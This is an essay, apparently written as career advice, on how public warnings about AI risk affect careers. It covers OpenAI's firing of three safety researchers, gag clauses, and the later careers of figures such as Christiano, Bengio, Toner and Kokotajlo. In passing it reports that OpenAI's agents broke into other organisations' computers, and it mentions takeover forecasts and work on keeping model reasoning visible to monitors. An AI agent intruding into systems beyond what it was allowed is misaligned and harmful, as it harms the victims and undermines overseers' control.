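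### Speaking from inside an AI company

Safety researchers at AI companies disagree about whether to take a public stance. Those in favour say that officials notice when people warn of a catastrophe but keep building the technology that could cause it. If the researchers said openly that they wanted every company to stop, including their own, their warnings would be easier to believe. Cheerful interviews about technical work may even mislead listeners into thinking the scientists have everything under control.

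Others defend working quietly. They say that any large company controls its employees' contact with the press, that employees have permission to speak only as long as they don't cause embarrassing headlines, and that the press office may insist on editing a podcast. They think someone who says something inflammatory will probably lose that permission but keep her job, although she might lose the job too if she kept defying instructions. They worry more about the effect on colleagues, because executives may start to see all safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. They think an internal memo is safer and does more good.

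People can be more afraid of speaking publicly than the risk warrants. One researcher recalled being vaguely afraid to do so while working at OpenAI, even when leaving would hardly have mattered, and in hindsight often could not identify anything concrete to fear.

80,000 Hours can sound cautious when it advises job applicants, but it is bolder in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. In that piece, Wiblin wants staff to object "loudly and clearly" and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that employees will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. That gives leverage to people a company would hate to lose, who usually aren't new graduates.

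Employment contracts can restrict what people say even after they leave. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over its military work, told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that other British staff then found the same clause in their contracts. A Google executive told them the company wouldn't enforce it against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifetime ban for new recruits but has not changed existing contracts.

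British law already cancels such a clause where it would stop a "protected disclosure", meaning information that a worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and that tends to show a crime, a danger to health or safety, or a similar failure. An engineer who revealed that her employer had hidden a dangerous test result could probably rely on this. An article by her saying that all AI companies should slow down might not be protected, because an opinion about the industry doesn't reveal a particular failure. One employee told the Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could still "intimidate people", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

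### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi uses their posts to show that all three had been outspoken. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had explained why she signed "Pacing the Frontier".

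OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns or speaking out. The researchers deny sharing any secrets. They had been pressing for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it, and this work involved talking to outside safety groups.

They also say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI told Korbak that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though it had assigned him to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. It told Balesni that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. It told Wang that she had opened an executive's email, which she says she did by accident and reported at once. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the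 company had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's case harder to understand.

Wang is unlikely to have been dismissed for signing the letter. OpenAI had endorsed it, and 394 of its employees signed, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang was more than an ordinary signer, since she had coined the term "pacing", but so far nothing connects her dismissal to that. It is less clear what has happened to the other signers.

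The firings may discourage advocacy whatever the real reason was. Understanding AI points out that a company which had retaliated would have every incentive to deny it, so the remaining staff can't learn much from a denial. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang told the remaining staff they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

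Other employers may judge the same record differently. OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, of leaking company secrets to a reporter, which he denies. He had also publicly urged an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. METR has since hired him. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Their offices would presumably not hold the dismissals against the three researchers.

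Written rules would remove some of the guesswork. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model design. The student should ask any laboratory or think tank for its rules on outside speech before accepting a job there.

### Letters against one's own employer

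"Pacing the Frontier" was unusual because two of the signers' employers endorsed it. US government employees who signed letters criticising their own agencies have fared much worse.

At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, 35 people signed such a letter by name and 141 signed anonymously. The next day the agency put at least two signers on indefinite paid leave, according to TRT World's *Trump administration sends some FEMA staff on leave*. The notice said the leave wasn't meant as a punishment. The Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 staff on leave over their own letter.

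Wagner (2026), in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, reports that seven former employees of that agency have sued to get their jobs back. They claim the agency picked them out because they had fewer civil service protections than other signers, not because they had done anything wrong. They say they signed in a personal capacity. If they are right, a signer's risk of being fired depended less on the letter's content than on how easily the agency could fire that person. A new researcher at CAISI would be in a similar position, so she would take a much bigger risk by signing a letter against the Commerce Department in her first year than by signing one about AI companies before she applied.

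## People who moved from public warning into government, think tanks and research

Several people who warned in public that AI could escape human control later took senior posts in government, think tanks or research. Their careers can't show how often a warning helps or hurts, because most of them were well known before they spoke and there is rarely any record of advocates whom employers turned down. But each case can show whether anyone objected to the appointment and what else the employer could judge the person on.

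### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI start-ups, argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to build what he called "God-like AI". Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that such AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to a note on an online copy of the *Financial Times* (2023) essay, the essay was briefly the most read story on the paper's website.

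About nine weeks later, on 18 June, the British government made Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce had £100 million to spend and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

The UK government gave reasons other than the essay for appointing Hogarth. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it cited the annual report on the state of AI that he had co-written since 2018, the companies he had founded and his connections across the industry. It also said that it was copying the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid years. Kate Bingham, the first chair of the Vaccine Taskforce, was also a venture capitalist, so ministers may have been looking for someone like Hogarth even without the essay.

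The essay could still have helped, because a chair who had just told a large audience that he took AI's risks seriously suited the government's plans. Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023) reported that a week earlier the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had pitched London as a possible global home for AI regulation, with a summit on AI's risks to follow.

The government publicly addressed the problem of Hogarth's investments. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots) or safety tools for them.

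### Paul Christiano under two presidents

Paul Christiano was more a researcher who answered questions about the danger frankly than a campaigner. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In a 2023 podcast interview he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at about 10 to 20 per cent.

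In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign because the Commerce Department was about to put Christiano in charge of safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. Its sources, at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation", said staff were outraged by his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves priority. Staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat didn't say whether its sources worked at NIST, and it didn't report any resignations.

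The reported complaint was mostly guilt by association, since it concerned a movement rather than anything specific Christiano had said. But Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists suggested a more professional reason for unease. He told VentureBeat that NIST's scientists were used to careful, grounded measurement, and that a programme to test for hypothetical risks was new territory for them. He also thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work, such as checking whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

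The US Commerce Department went ahead with Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, listed his training method, his Berkeley doctorate, the Alignment Research Center and a model-testing project he had launched, which became METR, but left out his estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

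VentureBeat's sources said that Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, had chosen him herself. If so, the objectors worked for the person who wanted him, which would explain why their objections failed. A junior applicant would not have a cabinet secretary to overrule future colleagues who dislike her associations.

Christiano also stayed on after Trump took office, in the same unit that lost Collin Burns as its director within days. By 2026 his title was senior technical adviser, which may have been a step down from head of AI safety. Among these careers, his continued employment is the best evidence that an administration with little sympathy for AI warnings will tolerate someone who gives them. But keeping an adviser takes less political effort than appointing one, and an adviser is much less visible than a director.

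### A critic on OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the safety and security committee, which oversees the company's safety practices.

The same day, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and said these were subjective beliefs, not results from a precise model.

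In this case the employer did cite the person's warnings as a qualification. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. His experience leading alignment research at OpenAI and working in government must have counted as well.

The appointment also has less flattering possible explanations. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, notes that it came while OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny because its agents had broken into other organisations' computers. A company in that position benefits from having a respected critic on its board. According to Financial News (2026), the appointment also added to suspicions that AI companies recruit people from government and universities to influence regulation.

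The new post, unlike the warnings, clearly limited his government work. The Foundation said he would recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In 2024, Commerce had given him the job of designing and running those evaluations.

Christiano's warnings became starker after that. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that on 9 November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI systems taking control within three years, and that an AI accident was the most likely cause of their deaths. That week, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) still described him as a CAISI adviser and an OpenAI Foundation board member. It is too early to tell whether he will lose either post because of the lectures.

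### Yoshua Bengio and the pause letter

Yoshua Bengio's career is the closest match to the graduate student's first dilemma, because he signed an open letter and later got a job that required impartiality. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That November, the British government announced at its AI safety summit that he would chair an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

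By then Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that made modern AI possible, and he was among the most cited living computer scientists. The governments that backed the report needed a chair with unquestioned scientific authority, and few people qualified. His signature didn't disqualify him, but a less eminent signer probably wouldn't have got the same offer.

The report also had safeguards against a biased chair. Dozens of other experts wrote it with Bengio, an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies commented on drafts, and the report summarised evidence without recommending policies. Readers who thought he exaggerated the danger could check the text against the research it cited. Outsiders would find it harder to check the fairness of someone hired to test models at CAISI, because she would probably work in a small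 team and sometimes on secret material.

### Helen Toner after the boardroom dispute

Helen Toner was one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and she resigned. The vote was private and so wasn't itself advocacy, but the dispute became world news and she has since defended her decision in public. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF in the interview *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the board no longer trusted Altman and wasn't getting the information it needed.

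Some of her trouble had started a month before the vote, when she and two colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, published a research paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman reportedly complained to her that it had harmed the company. Even a scholarly paper, one of the least conspicuous forms of advocacy, can cause a serious row when its author also helps to govern the organisation it criticises.

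Toner lost her OpenAI board seat but kept her job at the think tank CSET. In September 2025, 22 months after the vote, Georgetown University promoted her to lead it, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She had worked there since it opened in 2019, and the dean who announced her promotion called her instrumental in building it "from the ground up". He could judge her on six years of work, so the Altman affair was a small part of what he knew about her. CSET's main funder had also been Open Philanthropy, where she had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*.

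Congress has also been willing to hear from Toner, who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she answered "of course" when asked in November whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again.

Her manner may help, because an expert who sometimes tells her own side that it is too worried is harder to dismiss as an alarmist. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), a radio interviewer asked how worried she was on a scale from one to ten, with ten meaning the world was about to end, and she said about four for today's systems. Infobae also reports that she criticised parts of the AI safety community for underestimating how well society can adapt to the threat of biological weapons.

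### Daniel Kokotajlo, who started his own employer

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI let departing staff keep their shares. In June he helped organise an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn the public.

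He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a detailed story of how AI might escape human control within a few years. Vice President J.D. Vance said the following month that he had read it.

Kokotajlo probably gained the most standing of this group from speaking out, since few people outside the field had heard of him before he resigned. But he created his own job, so he didn't have to persuade an employer to overlook his record. He depended on donors instead, and people who fund forecasts of AI catastrophe are unlikely to object to a forecaster who is worried about it.

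When an expert becomes known for a forecast, his reputation also depends on it. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi, who takes the risk seriously himself, wrote in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has AI progress accelerating explosively in 2027. Zvi expects some critics to call such forecasters "discredited" if this doesn't happen that year, even if they had left plenty of room for a later date.

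### What happened to the less senior

CAIP, the advocacy group Green-Lowe ran, should be the most useful case for someone starting out, because its staff were paid to advocate in Washington and had to find other work when it closed in 2025.

CAIP's employees had at least made contacts. The group held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and gave eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. That is more than the 50 people one of 80,000 Hours' experts would like an aspiring policy worker to meet, but the contacts weren't spread evenly among employees. One former employee, who wrote reports for the briefings, recalled meeting few congressional staff in person. A later employer who saw only CAIP's name would not know which kind of job an applicant had done there.

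CAIP's closure may itself have hurt former staff's job prospects. The same employee reported hearing from people familiar with the funding that the group's troubles came mainly from its own mistakes, above all hiring too fast and putting people in roles that didn't suit them. An interviewer who had heard this could hold it against former staff for reasons unrelated to AI risk. But nobody consulted for that account thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

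Thomas Larsen's career shows that an advocacy job can lead back to research. He founded CAIP in 2023 and left its leadership well before it closed. By April 2025 he was a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a co-author of "AI 2027". He had done technical research at MIRI before he began lobbying, so he was returning to a field where people knew his work, and his new colleagues shared his fears about AI.

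His successor, Jason Green-Lowe, also had an earlier profession. He spent more than ten years as a product safety litigator and adviser to non-profits, and has a Harvard law degree, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe*. Employers with no interest in AI still value those qualifications. A 23-year-old whose only full-time job had been at CAIP would have much less to fall back on.

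No one seems to have published a tally of where the rest of the staff went. Even if a complete tally showed that eight of ten people had found policy jobs, the true success rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Judging CAIP's effect on their careers would also require knowing how similar people who hadn't worked there had done.

There is even less public evidence about former organisers from PauseAI and Encode. Accounts of them moving into a government agency, a congressional office or a think tank are hard to find, and so are accounts by people who believe an employer rejected them because of their advocacy. Rejected applicants have little reason to publish their stories, since the next employer may read them.

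There may also be few such people. The former CAIP employee thought that most paid advocates on AI safety had at least ten years' experience and that beginners had few ways in. More than ten fellowships trained people for research, but none prepared them directly for advocacy. If few beginners get paid advocacy jobs, few can later move from those jobs into government, whatever employers think of their advocacy.

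### Moves in the other direction

Holly Elmore worked as a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities until 2023, when she left to campaign for a pause in AI development and set up PauseAI US. Organisers are especially at risk of making mistakes in publicity, and Elmore described one of hers after a protest at OpenAI's office in February 2024. She had written that OpenAI had changed its charter, the company's guiding document, when it had actually changed its usage policy on military work. She corrected the error where she could find it and told the protesters, but one still accused her of misleading people.

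When a researcher confuses two documents in a draft, a colleague or reviewer will usually catch it. Elmore was running communications almost alone, and journalists may already have copied the error. She has also written that some funders refused her grants because they disliked protests. Those grants were for more advocacy, so her account doesn't show how she would fare if she applied for a research post.

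Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 because the company and its competitors were racing to build systems that, in words quoted by Raj, they "may not be able to control". By November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. After two months, it is too soon to tell how the resignation will affect his career.

David Krueger went from public warning to government work and then back to advocacy. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, credits him with the idea for its one-sentence statement of May 2023, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He was then an assistant professor at Cambridge, and by September he was helping Hogarth's taskforce plan its research. By July 2026 he had founded Evitable, an advocacy group that wants to end what it calls the race to replace humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Calls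 for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

Moves from government into advocacy look more routine. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, employs a former senior defence official and a former Interior Department press secretary. This fits 80,000 Hours' view that government experience is good preparation for advocacy. But an advocacy group's staff list includes only people who went into advocacy, so it can't show whether moving the other way is harder.

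### The moves compared

| Person | Before | After | Time between | Reported objection | What else may explain the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth | Essay against the AI race, April 2023 | Chair of the UK taskforce, June 2023 | 9 weeks | Conflicts of interest from his investments | Industry contacts; the Vaccine Taskforce as a model |
| Christiano | Interview on takeover risk, 2023 | Head of AI safety at the US institute, April 2024 | About a year | NIST staff disliked his ties to effective altruism | Leading technical researcher; the Commerce Secretary's backing |
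| Christiano | Government adviser and critic of industry safeguards | OpenAI Foundation board, September 2026 | None | Suspicion that AI companies recruit officials to gain influence | Had led research at OpenAI; OpenAI was under scrutiny |
| Krueger | Idea for the extinction statement, May 2023 | Helped the UK taskforce plan research, September 2023 | 4 months | None widely reported | Cambridge academic in the field |
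| Bengio | Pause letter, March 2023 | Chair of the international report, November 2023 | 7 months | None widely reported | Turing Award |
| Toner | Critical paper and vote against Altman, late 2023 | Interim head of CSET, September 2025 | 22 months | Altman's complaint about the paper | At CSET since 2019 |
| Kokotajlo | Resignation and open letter, 2024 | Head of the AI Futures Project | Within a year | None widely reported | He founded it |
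| Larsen | Founded CAIP, 2023 | Researcher at the AI Futures Project by April 2025 | Less than two years | None widely reported | Earlier research at MIRI |
| Elmore | Researcher at Rethink Priorities | Founded PauseAI US | Direct move | Funders' dislike of protests; an error in publicity | Her own choice |
| Coxon | Researcher at Anthropic | Resigned with a public warning, September 2026 | None | None widely reported | His own choice |

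Earlier professional standing explains most of the moves into government and research at least as well as advocacy does. Bengio and Christiano had done work that the field depended on, Toner had helped build the organisation that promoted her, and Hogarth had spent years writing about AI and investing in it. Kokotajlo is the main exception.

The employers had also accepted, before they hired anyone, that advanced AI might be dangerous. Britain set up its taskforce and Biden's government created the US institute to study the risks, and OpenAI has a committee for them. These appointments don't show how a Treasury official or a sceptical senator would react to an advocate. Christiano's years in government under Trump come closest, but he was already working there when Trump took office.

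Timing probably mattered too. Hogarth, Krueger, Bengio and Christiano all got their government-backed posts between June 2023 and April 2024, when governments were quickly setting up new bodies and needed people who already understood the subject. None of these careers shows what happens to someone who signs a letter at 24 and applies for a job ten years later.

Before taking their posts, the seven people who moved from public warning had written essays, papers and forecasts, given interviews, signed letters and, in Larsen's case, run a lobbying group. None of them seems to have organised a protest or been arrested beforehand, and none of the four who went into government came from a campaign group.

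The absence of protest organisers from this list is only weak evidence that protesting harms later careers. If one in 50 prominent advocates organises protests, and protesting has no effect on later success, a list of seven successful people will contain no protest organiser about 87 per cent of the time. If the share is one in five, the figure is still about 21 per cent. The experiments described earlier are better evidence that arrests damage credibility.

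### Senior and junior advocates

A government that chooses a Turing Award winner has decided that his expertise outweighs the controversy over a letter. A manager with 100 applications for a junior research post may know almost nothing about each applicant, so the same letter is a much larger part of what she knows. It could help an applicant if the manager shares the cause, or give her an easy reason to reject the application.

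Seniority also changes the job itself, because a director has a recognised duty to object, while an employee depends on managers to tolerate objections. OpenAI put Christiano on a committee that is supposed to question its safety practices, and he criticised the company on the day he joined. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three outspoken researchers. It says it dismissed them for how they had handled information, so the dismissals don't prove that it punishes junior critics.

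The famous advocates were also better placed to withstand a career setback. Bengio had a university chair, Hogarth had his businesses, and Toner still had CSET when she left OpenAI's board. Kokotajlo took a real financial risk, but he had several years' experience and a network of people willing to support his next project. A graduate student might have rent to pay and only one reference, from a campaign group that no longer exists.

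A beginner could do part of what Kokotajlo did. In August 2021, when he was a little-known researcher at another non-profit, he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026, and OpenAI hired him the following year. There is no public evidence that the forecast got him the job, but an employer could read its reasoning and, as the years passed, check it against events.
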